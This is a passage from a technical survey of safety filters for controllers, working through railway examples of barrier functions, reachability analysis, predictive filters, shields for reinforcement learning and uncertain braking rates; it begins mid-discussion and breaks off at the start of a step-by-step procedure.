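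High-order barrier functions solve this by applying the condition twice. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, write them as a cascade of constraints, each with its own decay rate. For the train, the first step requires the remaining distance to shrink no faster than γ₁ times itself:

γ₁(e − p) − v ≥ 0.

This expression contains the speed, so the command affects its rate of change. Applying the barrier condition to it with a rate γ₂ gives

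u ≤ γ₁γ₂(e − p) − (γ₁ + γ₂)v.

If a train starts with both e − p and γ₁(e − p) − v at or above zero, they stay there. A constraint needs more steps of the same kind if the command first appears in its third or fourth derivative. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) uses a two-step version for a car that follows another vehicle.

The extra step makes the safe set smaller. The smaller set limits speed in proportion to the remaining distance, whereas a train that brakes steadily can stop in time from a speed proportional to the square root of that distance. At the edge of the smaller set, the filter requires braking at γ₁v. A train with a top speed of 20 m/s and B = 1 m/s² can always brake that hard only if γ₁ is at most 0.05. At top speed it must then be at least 400 metres from the end, twice its stopping distance. With γ₁ = 0.1, the set would include a train at 20 m/s with 200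 metres left, and the filter would require braking at 2 m/s², which is beyond the train's capability. The earlier function, e − p − v²/2B, avoids both problems because it includes the stopping distance, but few machines have such a convenient formula.

### When no command is permitted

The invariance theorem assumes that the filter can always find a command that satisfies the condition. Many published results make this easy by assuming unlimited actuators. For example, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a solution always exists. It includes a system of the same type as the train (the command sets the acceleration) that satisfies these conditions for every positive α. That system's input is unrestricted, so the example is little evidence that a solution always exists for a train with weak brakes.

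Autenrieb and colleagues warn that finding a permitted command now does not ensure that one will exist later. For example, the train with α = 2 might be able to increase its braking by only 0.3 m/s² every half second. At 210 metres, it can coast without violating any constraint. Half a second later, it has 200 metres left and needs full braking at 1 m/s², but it can reach only 0.3 m/s². Their method can include such a limit by solving for the change in command, but it still checks the constraints at only one moment at a time. To get a lasting guarantee, the designer has to include the current braking force in the state and find a smaller safe set that allows for the time braking takes to build up, as in the proofs for freight trains with air brakes.

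Constraints can also conflict. A train that has to stay behind its leader but within radio range has both a cap and a floor on its acceleration, and the floor may be above the cap. A speed limit and a stopping point don't conflict in this way because both cap the acceleration, so the filter can obey the lower cap.

A common remedy is to add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate a constraint by an amount ε, and to penalize the violation. The problem then always has a solution. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a convex problem, a large enough penalty proportional to ε leaves the answer unchanged whenever the original constraints can be met, but a penalty on ε² alone does not.

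Suppose the controller requests an acceleration of 0.3 m/s² and the limit is −0.5 m/s². With a penalty of 9ε², the filter applies −0.42 m/s², even though the train could brake at 0.5 m/s². With a linear penalty of 1.6ε or more, it applies exactly −0.5 m/s². The linear weight needed depends on the request, so a weight chosen for ordinary requests could be too small for an extreme one.

Slack weakens the guarantee even with the right penalty. If the filter relaxes the barrier condition to dh/dt ≥ −αh − ε, the earlier proof shows only that h stays above −ε/α. For the stopping function, this means the stopping distance could be too long by up to ε/α metres. This bound is useful only if a limit on ε is known in advance.

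Another option is to let the filter raise α for a penalty. At the edge of the set, where h is zero, the value of α makes no difference, so the set stays invariant as long as a solution exists. But raising α does not increase the train's braking power. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) adds a relaxation variable to each of several constraints and states that this preserves invariance. In the paper's simulations of a wheeled robot, the relaxed filter kept finding safe commands where a conventional high-order filter failed.

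### Between one command and the next

The barrier condition applies at every instant, but a computer sets a command and holds it until the next cycle. Suppose the example train is travelling at 20 m/s with 215 metres left, α = 2 and a control period of half a second. Here h = 15 metres, and the filter permits acceleration at 0.5 m/s². Half a second later, the train has 204.94 metres left and needs 205.03 to stop. It is 9 centimetres outside the safe set, although it satisfied the condition when the filter checked. With α = 4, the filter permits the same acceleration with only 207.5 metres left, and the train ends the period 7.6 metres short of its stopping distance.

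*Unifying Complementarity Constraints and Control Barrier Functions for Safe Whole-Body Robot Control* (2025) shows that setting the decay rate to one divided by the control period makes the barrier condition match a forecast one period ahead that assumes h changes at a constant rate. For the train, this gives a decay rate of 2 per second. The remaining 9 centimetres arise because h's rate of change varies during the period.

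Liu and colleagues remove this error by adding a margin. If Δ is the control period and the second derivative of h never exceeds M in size during it, they require

dh/dt ≥ (h·e^(−αΔ) − h)/Δ + MΔ/2.

The first term on the right sets a target for h, which must end the period no lower than exponential decay would have brought it. The second term allows for the worst possible curvature during the period. For the train, M is 0.75 m/s² and the target for h is 5.5 metres. At 215 metres, the permitted command drops from acceleration at 0.5 m/s² to braking at 0.06 m/s². As Δ shrinks to zero, the formula becomes the ordinary barrier condition.

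*Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) uses similar margins, with the control period setting an upper bound on the decay rate and the safety certificate setting a lower bound. Its filter keeps the barrier function non-negative throughout each period if a permitted command exists at the start of that period.

Even a condition written for discrete steps from the beginning can leave the time between samples unprotected. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) notes that discrete-time barrier functions enforce safety only at the sample times, so a swinging load might hit something between them. The stopping rule that Platzer and Quesel proved also covers the time between samples, because it uses the exact motion of the train over a whole period. This requires equations of motion with a usable solution or a proven bound.

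### Safe but stuck

Invariance does not ensure that a system reaches its destination. A robot that stops in front of an obstacle it could have driven around has failed at its task, whereas a filter that stops a train at the end of its movement authority has worked as intended.

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) add a filter to a controller that would otherwise bring a system to its target from any starting point. They show that the filtered system can come to rest at other points, where the controller pushes straight out of the safe set and the filter exactly cancels the push. For example, if a round obstacle lies between a robot and its target, the robot may come to rest on the near side of the obstacle.

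These unwanted equilibria always lie on the edge of the safe set. Changing α or choosing a different barrier function for the same set does not move them. Many are saddle points, which the system reaches only if it approaches along exactly the right path and leaves after a small disturbance. Others are traps that attract all nearby trajectories. For systems with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues prove that the number of unwanted equilibria is odd, so there is always at least one. If there are three, two are saddle points and the third is a trap. They also give an example of a non-convex obstacle for which a trap exists whichever stabilising controller the designer uses.

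The remedies therefore involve more than retuning α. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) derives conditions for linear systems that separate designs with unwanted equilibria from designs that always reach the target. Filters with several barrier functions can also leave the system stuck. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extends the analysis to these filters and reviews ways to avoid deadlock. One method changes the function that measures progress towards the target. Another trains a group of neural networks to predict how long the system will be stuck, then adjusts the filter to shorten that time.

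A filter can also satisfy its constraint while another part of the state grows without bound. Suppose a filter's only constraint is that a train must keep moving at 1 m/s or more. If the controller commands a stop at a platform, the filter overrides it, and the train continues past the station indefinitely with the constraint satisfied throughout. Choi and colleagues study this problem in general, for variables that the barrier function leaves out. The filter can push its constraint in only one direction, so they ask whether pushes in that direction are enough to keep the remaining variables bounded. If they are, and some further conditions hold (in one theorem, a sufficiently high decay rate), the whole state stays bounded. They recommend checking this before using a barrier filter.

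### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the safe set instead of relying on a designer's guess. It treats safety as a game between the command and a disturbance such as wind, a slope or weak brakes. For each starting state, the value function V gives the smallest safety margin that will ever occur under the commands that keep this margin largest against the worst disturbance. The safe set contains the states where V is positive.

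For the example train, the margin is the distance to the end of the authority, and the best command is full braking. The smallest margin is the distance left when the train stops, so V = e − p − v²/2B, which is the same barrier function as before. If a disturbance can reduce the braking rate by up to 0.2 m/s², B − 0.2 replaces B, as in Platzer and Quesel's envelope for uncertain acceleration.

Most systems have no such formula, so a computer calculates V on a grid of states. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) uses a grid of 101 by 281 by 181 points, or about 5 million, for a simulated robot with two position coordinates and a heading. Each additional variable with 100 values would multiply the number of points by 100.

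The usual reachability filter, called least restrictive, passes every command while V is positive and switches to the safest command when V reaches zero. A computer that acts only at intervals can make this switch too late. Borquez tested this at control periods from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, using a controller designed to ignore obstacles. Between 5 and 11 of the 100 runs at each period were free of collisions.

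The remedy was to switch to the safe controller earlier, at the edge of a larger set containing every state from which the worst command and the worst disturbance together could make the robot unsafe within one period. Between 67 and 86 runs out of 100 were then free of collisions. The paper includes a proof that the larger set guarantees safety, but robots still collided in simulations with a perfect model and perfect measurements, and Borquez concedes that the method gives no full guarantee. The proof assumes that the safe controller can keep the robot safe once it takes over, but that controller was also designed for continuous updates. This is less of a problem for trains, because full braking remains the right command for the whole period, while the best steering command for a robot can change as it turns.

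Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, address the sudden switch and the size of the grid, two other weaknesses of reachability. Their modified value function includes a decay rate, so the filter can use it like a barrier function and make small corrections by projection. Because their racing car model has eight state variables, they trained a neural network to approximate the function instead of computing it on a grid. Uniform sampling rarely picks the states that matter most, so they also calculated trajectories that barely stay on the track and added these to the training data. This reduced failure rates in simulation, and the filter ran in about 3 milliseconds. The network only approximates the true value function, so the exact method's guarantee does not apply to it.

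### Planning a stop at every step

A predictive safety filter makes a new plan in each cycle instead of computing a large safe set in advance. The plan must start with a command as close as possible to the requested one, satisfy every constraint for a fixed number of steps (the horizon), and end in a small terminal set where staying safe is easy. For a train, the terminal set could be all states in which the train is stationary within its authority. The filter applies the plan's first command, then plans again in the next cycle.

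The guarantee comes from reusing the previous plan. After the filter applies the first command of a valid plan, the remaining commands still lead to the terminal set. Adding one command that keeps the system there, such as holding the brakes on, restores the plan to full length. So if the filter finds a valid plan in the first cycle, one exists in every later cycle too. Schoellig and colleagues call this property recursive feasibility. It holds only if the system moves as the model predicts or the filter leaves enough margin for the difference.

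By the same argument, if the solver finds no new plan in time, the machine can keep following the last valid one until it reaches the terminal set. Hobbs and colleagues observe that the program proposing the plans therefore needs no guarantee of its own. It can even be a neural network, as long as something checks each plan before the filter relies on it.

The horizon must be long enough for the train to reach the terminal set. Braking at 1 m/s², a train takes 20 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, or 40 half-second periods. A filter with a 10-second horizon would find no plan at that speed, however much clear track lay ahead. A larger terminal set allows a shorter horizon. If the set contains every state from which full braking stops the train in time, one step is enough. The filter's test for a request to accelerate fully then becomes the stopping rule that Platzer and Quesel proved.

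Simpler versions simulate the requested command for one step, followed by a fixed backup controller, instead of optimising the whole plan. If the backup succeeds, the request passes, and otherwise the backup takes over. A barrier filter can use the same simulation. In a method that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the filter requires every point along the simulated backup trajectory to meet a barrier condition, which allows gradual corrections without a formula for the safe set. In practice, the computer can check only a limited number of points.

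Predictive filters can also keep a machine safe but stop it from completing its task. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car whose learned controller proposed routes to four parking spaces and gave each a weight. A conventional filter tried to stay close to the route with the highest weight. In 50 scenarios where a wall blocked the preferred side, this filter avoided the wall but never reached a space. Their filter compared each plan with all four routes together. With a 2-second horizon, it parked in 99 of 100 scenarios (50 with the wall and 50 without) and had no collisions. However, its plans do not have to end in a terminal safe set, so the argument for recursive feasibility does not apply, and the absence of collisions was observed in simulation but not proven.

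### Choosing between the three

The comparison below follows Schoellig and colleagues.

| Type of filter | Work done in advance | Work in each cycle | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Very heavy; grows exponentially with the number of state variables | Looking up a stored value | Least cautious; close to the largest possible safe set |
| Control barrier function | Finding a valid function, which is hard for most nonlinear systems | One small optimisation problem | Usually more cautious, because the safe set is smaller than necessary |
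| Predictive | Finding a small terminal set and a controller for it | Optimising a whole plan | Depends on the horizon and the terminal set |

The predictive filter's optimization problem is easy to solve reliably when the model and constraints are linear. For nonlinear models, the problem is generally not convex, and a solver may find a poor plan or fail to find one.

For a train with a constant braking rate on level track, all three methods can use the same safe set, and the barrier function takes the least computation because its formula is already known. If the model of a long freight train needs a separate brake pressure for each of 100 cars, the value function would be too large to store on a grid, and it would be difficult to find a barrier function that is not far too cautious. A predictive filter is the most practical of the three for such a train because it needs only a model that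 it can simulate faster than real time.

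## Shields computed in advance for signals, points and other discrete choices

Signals and points have only a few positions, so a filter cannot slightly adjust an unsafe request as it can a brake command. If the system has finitely many states, a computer can build a shield by examining every state before the controller runs and recording which actions are safe in each.

### A rule, a model and a game

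Shields began as a way to correct conventional control software. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learned controllers. The method starts from a safety rule and a finite model of the environment. In one example, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres and must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the inlet valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds.

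They write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With one step per second, the rule for opening the valve is

G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

G means "always" and X means "one step later", so a valve that opens at the next step must stay open for the two steps after that. A program translates the rules into an automaton, a small machine whose state records only what the rules depend on, here including how long ago the valve last moved.

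The model can be crude. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed, and flows out at between 0 and 1 litre per second. The learned controller's task is to save heating energy, but the model leaves energy out because the rule doesn't depend on it.

The program combines the automaton and the model into a game. The environment picks any behaviour that the model allows, the controller picks an action, and the controller loses if the rule is ever broken. The winning region, or safe set, contains the states from which the controller can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. CESAR uses algebra to solve a similar game for trains, but this game doesn't need it because it has finitely many states.

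Rules of this kind state that something bad never happens, so a finite record is enough to prove a violation. "Every train leaves within ten minutes" is such a rule, but "every train eventually leaves" is not, because a train might still leave later however long it has waited. The deadline matters on a railway because keeping every signal red forever would satisfy a rule that only forbids collisions.

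### Working backwards from an overflow

To find the winning region, the program works backwards from the states that break the rule. It adds every state from which the environment can force the system into this set, whatever the controller does, and repeats until it finds no more. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

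The tank overflows at 100 litres, and the level can rise by up to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, 98 litres is too much. If it has to stay open for two, 96 litres is too much, because the level could reach 98 with one second still to go. The same reasoning for three seconds gives the last row.

| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Levels from which the environment can force an overflow |
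|---|---|
| 1 | 98 litres or more |
| 2 | 96 litres or more |
| 3 | 94 litres or more |

The shield therefore blocks opening the valve at 94 litres or more. 94 litres with the valve closed is still a safe state, because the controller can leave it closed. At 93 litres the level can reach at most 99 before the valve may close again, so the shield permits opening. By the same reasoning, the shield blocks closing the valve below 4 litres. The complete game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

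### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before the controller chooses by giving it a list of the safe actions. This is called action masking. It requires a learning program that accepts such a list, and several standard ones have versions that do.

The shield can instead check the controller's choice after it is made and replace it if it is unsafe. This works with any controller, including one already trained without the shield. The designer must choose the replacement. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) suggests a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action that the controller rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues let the controller submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

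Training is harder when the shield replaces an unsafe action, because the reward then results from an action the controller did not choose. If the designer assigns that reward to the original choice, the controller may keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Penalizing the original choice discourages it but doesn't guarantee that the controller will stop making it. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

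A "pre-shield" usually acts before the controller makes each choice and a "post-shield" acts after it, but *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) uses the terms for a shield used during training and one added after training.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible. The shields are correct because the winning region is invariant, meaning that every state in it has at least one action that keeps the system inside, whatever the environment does next.

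The proof of minimal interference shows that, for every action the shield blocks, the model allows a sequence of environment moves that ends in a violation however the controller responds. Permitting the action would mean relying on the real environment never to make those moves, so a less restrictive shield would need a more precise model.

The guarantee holds under three conditions.

- The model must allow for everything the real environment can do. If the inlet can deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. The game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the computation takes no precautions against it.
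- The rule must express what the engineers meant. The tank's shield would let the water boil, because no rule mentions temperature.
- The system must start in the winning region. No shield can rescue a tank that starts at 97 litres with a valve that has just opened.

The shield also needs correct information about the system's current state. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the object ahead.

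### Allowing a limited risk

A worst-case model sometimes leaves no safe action at all. If any gust of wind might push a drone into a building, a shield that excludes every risk may keep the drone on the ground. Probabilistic shields instead give each outcome a probability and permit actions whose risk is small enough. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′).

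The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the probability of reaching s′, and r(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a later violation, assuming the safest choices from then on. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state where r is 0.01, and otherwise to one where r is 0.3. Its risk is 0.009 + 0.03 = 0.039, so a shield permits it if the threshold is 0.05 but blocks it if the threshold is 0.03. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky action. Designers often count violations only within a fixed number of steps, because over unlimited time even a tiny recurring risk makes a violation nearly certain.

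The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risk over a whole journey can exceed it. Suppose a controller faces ten decisions in a row, each with a harmless option and one that has a 5% chance of disaster. A shield with a 5% threshold permits the dangerous option every time, because it calculates each risk as if the controller will be careful afterwards. A controller that always takes the dangerous option has about a 40% chance of disaster. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but accept it, because shields that track past risks tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

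*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when some risk is permitted, no shield can guarantee safety without sometimes interfering with acceptable controllers. Suppose a system is equally likely to reach either of two places, each offering a safe action and a fatal one, and the permitted overall risk is 50%. A controller meets this limit if it would choose the fatal action in only one of the places. But the shield sees only the place the system reached. If it blocks the fatal action there, it may interfere with an acceptable controller. If it permits the action in both places, the risk can reach 100%. When the permitted risk is zero, the classical shield is both safe and as permissive as possible.

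The solution is to choose which acceptable controllers the shield leaves alone. The program starts with the classical shield and goes through a log of the controller's past decisions, permitting each one only if the worst-case risk of the whole shield stays within the limit. In a simulated drone delivery with a risk limit of 20%, a controller trained only for reward had a 24% chance of crashing. An existing type of probabilistic shield permitted all of its actions, so it did not reduce the risk. The classical shield removed the risk but permitted only 21% of the controller's choices, while the new shield permitted 66% and kept the risk at 20%. The new shield needed far more data, and most test cases took about 40,000 construction steps to approach their best result.

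The limits in these experiments ranged from 1% to 20%. Railway targets are much lower. For example, the FRA tolerates a 0.0005% chance of an overrun for freight trains. So the absolute kind of shield is the relevant one for keeping trains apart.

### Two Danish stations

Karra, Larsen and colleagues computed such a shield for the lights and points of two stations in *Safe and Time-Optimal Control for Railway Games* (2019). Their track consists of sections joined by points, with lights at the ends. Each train has a fixed direction and a target section. The controller sets the lights and points, and the environment decides when each train reaches the end of its section. The controller loses if two trains are ever in the same section. The controller may not turn a green light red in front of a moving train, because the train could not stop instantly.

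The work has two stages, both using the tool UPPAAL Stratego. In the safety stage, a train may cross a section instantly or stay there forever, and the tool computes the most permissive strategy that avoids collisions in every case. This strategy lists all the safe settings for each situation, so it is a shield, and it remains safe if a train is late or breaks down. In the optimisation stage, each train takes a random time to cross each section, and reinforcement learning searches the safe settings for those that bring all trains to their targets soonest.

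An example from the study shows why the safety argument should not depend on timing. Train A is heading right and needs 2 time units on average to cross its section. Train B is heading left towards it and needs 4 on average to cross its own section and 1 for the next, and then enters A's section. A controller that leaves every light green and relies on the points to send A onto another track avoids a collision only if A leaves before B arrives.

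With exactly average times there is no problem, because A leaves after 2 minutes and B arrives after 5. But the study uses exponentially distributed times, which vary widely. When two such processes compete, each finishes first with a probability proportional to its rate, which is one divided by its average time. B therefore finishes its first section before A leaves with probability

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

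Exponential times have no memory, so A's remaining time is still 2 minutes on average. B then finishes the 1-minute section before A leaves with probability

1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

The trains crash if both happen, which has a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, or about 22%. Other distributions would give other figures. The safe strategy reduces the probability of a crash to zero under any distribution by keeping the lights red until a train reaches the end of its section, then setting the points so that the trains take separate tracks.

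The controller can still optimise A's route. A can take a direct route that averages 13 minutes or a route through B's original section that averages 10. The faster route is safe if B has already left, and a controller that waits to see what B does can use it.

Lyngby station has 11 sections, 14 lights and 6 points in the model. Aalborg has 26 sections, 41 lights and 14 points, excluding its cargo tracks. The table gives the computing time in seconds, and the columns for both stages include the safety stage.

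| Trains | Lyngby, safety stage | Lyngby, both stages | Aalborg, safety stage | Aalborg, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 67 | 0.24 | 651 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 144 | 17 | 1,501 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 244 | 859 | 3,990 |
| 5 | 56 | 382 | timed out | – |

Under the optimised strategies, the expected time until every train had arrived was between about 1 and 3 minutes at Lyngby and under a minute at Aalborg. Karra and colleagues also simulated the safe strategy without optimisation for one of the five trains at Lyngby. In most of 1,000 runs, the train had not arrived after 8 minutes, whereas with optimisation it took 1.6 minutes on average. A safe strategy can therefore be of little practical use unless the choices it leaves open are made well. The study did not compare the learned strategy with a human dispatcher or a good timetable.

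Learning also did not always find the best strategy. At Lyngby, three trains took 2.6 time units on average while four took 2.3, even though the three-train problem was the four-train problem with one train removed.

The model also leaves out some dangers. It assumes that trains pass over points instantly, and nothing in it stops the controller from moving points under a train, which could cause a derailment. It assumes that each train occupies one section at a time, so it cannot represent a long train straddling two sections. Karra and colleagues thank their reviewers for finding a flaw in the original model that could have made the controller unsafe, and the tool would have computed a strategy even with that flaw.

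### How a shield differs from an interlocking

This shield forbids much the same conflicting settings of signals and points as an existing interlocking, but it also provides the whole set of safe settings in advance, which an optimiser needs in order to compare them. An interlocking handles one request at a time. A signaller or a traffic management system requests a route, and the interlocking grants it if the route is free of conflicts.

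The shield can also prevent deadlocks. An interlocking that only excludes conflicts could let two trains advance, without breaking any rule, until they face each other on a single track and neither can proceed. Karra and colleagues require the controller to give at least one train a green light whenever it sets the lights. If these two trains are the only ones left, any such setting would cause a crash, so the backward computation rules out the moves that lead to the deadlock.

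Unlike the shield in this study, an interlocking locks points while a train is passing over them. A railway using a learned dispatcher could therefore keep its interlocking as the final check and use the shield to limit the dispatcher's requests. An error in the shield's model would then delay trains but should not cause a collision. Shields can also limit a train's speed, once designers divide speed and distance into steps.

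### Too many states

The main obstacle to computing shields for larger stations is the number of states. In the Lyngby model, a train can be at either end of any of 11 sections, which gives 22 positions. Each light and each set of points doubles the total. With five trains, that makes 22⁵ × 2²⁰, or about 5 trillion states. Aalborg has about 10²⁵.

Karra and colleagues avoided most of these. Their controller sets only the lights and points next to a train and leaves the others in a default position. They also removed settings that would send a train where it could no longer reach its target. Neither step rules out the fastest strategy. However, going from three trains to four at Aalborg still multiplied the time for the safety stage by 52. The researchers argue that more than three trains should rarely approach such a station at once. That may be true of Aalborg, but it would not help with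 a busy junction or a whole line.

The most important way to reduce the computation is to leave out of the model everything that does not affect safety, as the tank model leaves out energy. Koenighofer and colleagues report that shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but warn that real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer's tool, Tempest, still stores each state separately, which limits it to small problems. They plan to add symbolic methods, which use formulas to represent large sets of states.

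Another method uses the fact that independent moves often lead to the same result in any order. If two trains move at opposite ends of a station, the program may need to examine only one of the two orders. *Stubborn Set Reduction for Two-Player Reachability Games* (2019) used this method to shrink an untimed version of the Lyngby game. A 2021 extension to timed games brought little benefit on a simplified Lyngby model, where the computation was about twice as fast with two trains, hardly faster with three, and more than three times slower with four.

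A shield can also do its computing while the system runs. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) evaluates actions by looking a limited number of steps ahead, so the program only has to examine states that the system approaches. A look-ahead that is too short can permit unsafe actions. In the water tank, a two-second look-ahead would permit opening the valve at 95 litres, because the level cannot pass 99 within that time. But the level could reach 101 one second later, before the valve is allowed to close.

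Large problems can sometimes be split up. Pranger and Könighofer cite work that computes a separate shield for each of several controllers, each relying on guarantees from the others. This could suit a railway divided into stations, if each station can guarantee when and where it will hand over a train.

For machines with continuous motion, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* divides the states into cells and estimates by simulation where each action leads, so the evidence that the resulting shields are safe is partly statistical. Storing a shield for a fine grid also takes an enormous table. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) turns the shield into a smaller decision tree that permits exactly the same actions, and UPPAAL Stratego can use this tree directly during learning.

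All these methods need someone to supply a model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) instead builds one from the controller's experience. This reduces accidents during training but cannot rule them out.

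## Guarantees when the model of the train is wrong or changes

The proofs and barrier functions above depend on the braking rate B, which is easy to get wrong on a real railway. Braking through the wheels is limited by their grip on the rail, called adhesion, which is measured by a friction coefficient µ. If every wheel brakes, the greatest possible deceleration is roughly 9.8µ m/s². According to Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2007), µ is typically at least 0.20 on dry rail, but can fall to 0.10 in wet weather and below 0.03 in severe cases. *A novel methodology for developing ultra-low adhesion leaf layers* (Jaffe, White and colleagues, 2023) puts the minimum for safe operation at 0.1.

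The stopping distance is v²/2B, so halving the braking rate doubles it. The table shows a train travelling at 20 m/s on level track.

| Braking rate (m/s²) | Friction coefficient needed | Stopping distance (m) | Stopping time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 400 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 667 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 200 |

Gradient, load and brake condition also affect stopping distance. A 1% downhill slope reduces deceleration by about 0.1 m/s², which adds 22 metres to the 200-metre stop and 100 metres to the 400-metre one. If the brakes supply a fixed force, a train that is 20% heavier needs 240 metres instead of 200. Losing one of four equal brakes raises the distance from 200 metres to 267.

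### Proving safety for the worst value

A robust filter uses the worst value in a stated range, as Platzer and Quesel's envelope for uncertain acceleration does. If the braking rate may lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.0 m/s², the filter uses 0.5 everywhere. The guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, and it holds however suddenly the braking rate changes within that range.

The cautious filter slows trains on good rails. A train that brakes at 1.0 m/s² can cover the last 400 metres before a stop in 30 seconds, 10 at full speed and 20 braking, but under the filter it needs 40. On an idealised moving-block line without stations, trains 200 metres long could follow each other every 20 seconds with the higher braking rate and every 30 seconds with the lower one, so the lower rate would cut the line's capacity by a third. Extending the filter's range of braking rates down to 0.3 m/s² would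 raise the interval to 43 seconds.

ETCS uses fixed allowances of this kind. The inputs listed in ERA (2022) include the reductions for brake variation and wet rails, and three maximum decelerations for slippery rails. *ETCS Braking curves*, from the Czech signalling supplier AŽD, found that ETCS may intervene even when an automatic train is braking gently and would stop 30 metres short of its target. This happens because two assumptions in the calculation make the curves too restrictive.

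### Learning a parameter while driving

An adaptive filter is meant to recover some of this lost performance by learning about the machine as it runs. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a form in which the controller keeps updating an estimate of the unknown parameters, and the safe set depends on those parameters.

Researchers often test such filters on simulated cars that follow another car. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) compares a robust filter with an adaptive one, neither of which is given the car's rolling resistance or air drag. The robust filter brakes far earlier than necessary, while the adaptive one learns the resistance, brakes less and follows more closely without violating the safety condition. The example overstates the benefit of adaptation for trains, which have much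 less resistance to learn. With the usual formula for resistance, the paper's coefficients slow the car by about 1.3 m/s² at 20 m/s, which is more than full braking in the train example.

Adaptation can also prevent violations. *Safety Embedded Adaptive Control Using Barrier States* (2025) simulates a car that has a target speed of 24 m/s but must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind a leader travelling at 14 m/s. The filter keeps this gap only when it adapts.

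Resistance acts on a car all the time, so ordinary driving provides data about it. In general, the motion has to vary enough to reveal the unknown parameters, a condition called persistency of excitation. In *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vanishing Conservativeness Under Persistency of Excitation* (2024), the extra caution disappears if this condition holds.

Adhesion is harder to learn because it is a limit that can be found only by approaching it. The Contact Patch's *Friction between wheel and rail* explains that a wheel transmitting force creeps slightly against the rail. The creep grows in proportion to the force until the force nears the limit. Braking at 0.3 m/s² therefore shows that µ is at least 0.03, but gives little indication of whether it is 0.05 or 0.20.

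Some filters described as adaptive adjust their own settings rather than learn about the machine. *Auxiliary-Variable Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2025) simulates a car whose available deceleration is constant or falls steadily. In one run with very weak brakes, the filter had no permitted command after 25.3 seconds because the car had too little distance left to brake.

### Proofs with bounds that tighten

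In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add learning to the machine-checked train proofs. They prove the control envelope safe once, with symbols for the bounds on unknown quantities, and the shield fills in better values for those bounds during the journey.

In one model, a command u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.1 m/s², a train commanded to brake at 1 m/s² will slow by at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 m/s², so the shield must allow 400 metres for a stop from 20 m/s. If measurements narrow the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05 m/s², the guaranteed braking rate rises to 0.85 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 235 metres. The proof requires that tighter bounds never shrink the safe set, so learning never makes a safe state unsafe.

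Another model has an unknown slope that varies along the track. The designer supplies a worst value for the slope's effect and a limit k on how much this effect can change per metre. The train takes noisy measurements ωᵢ at positions xᵢ. At position x, the shield combines them into the upper bound

Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + zσ√(Σ λᵢ²).

The weights λᵢ add up to one, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z depends on the accepted probability of error. For a probability of one in ten million, z is about 5.2.

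Suppose σ is 0.05 m/s², k is 0.0005 m/s² per metre, and the train measures every 10 metres. A single measurement at the train's position needs a margin of 0.26 m/s² for noise. Averaging the latest 16 measurements with equal weights reduces the noise margin to 0.065 m/s² but adds 0.0375 m/s² for distance, for a total of about 0.10 m/s². Averaging the latest 100 gives a total of 0.27 m/s², because most of those measurements come from too far back.

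In each control cycle, the shield works as follows.

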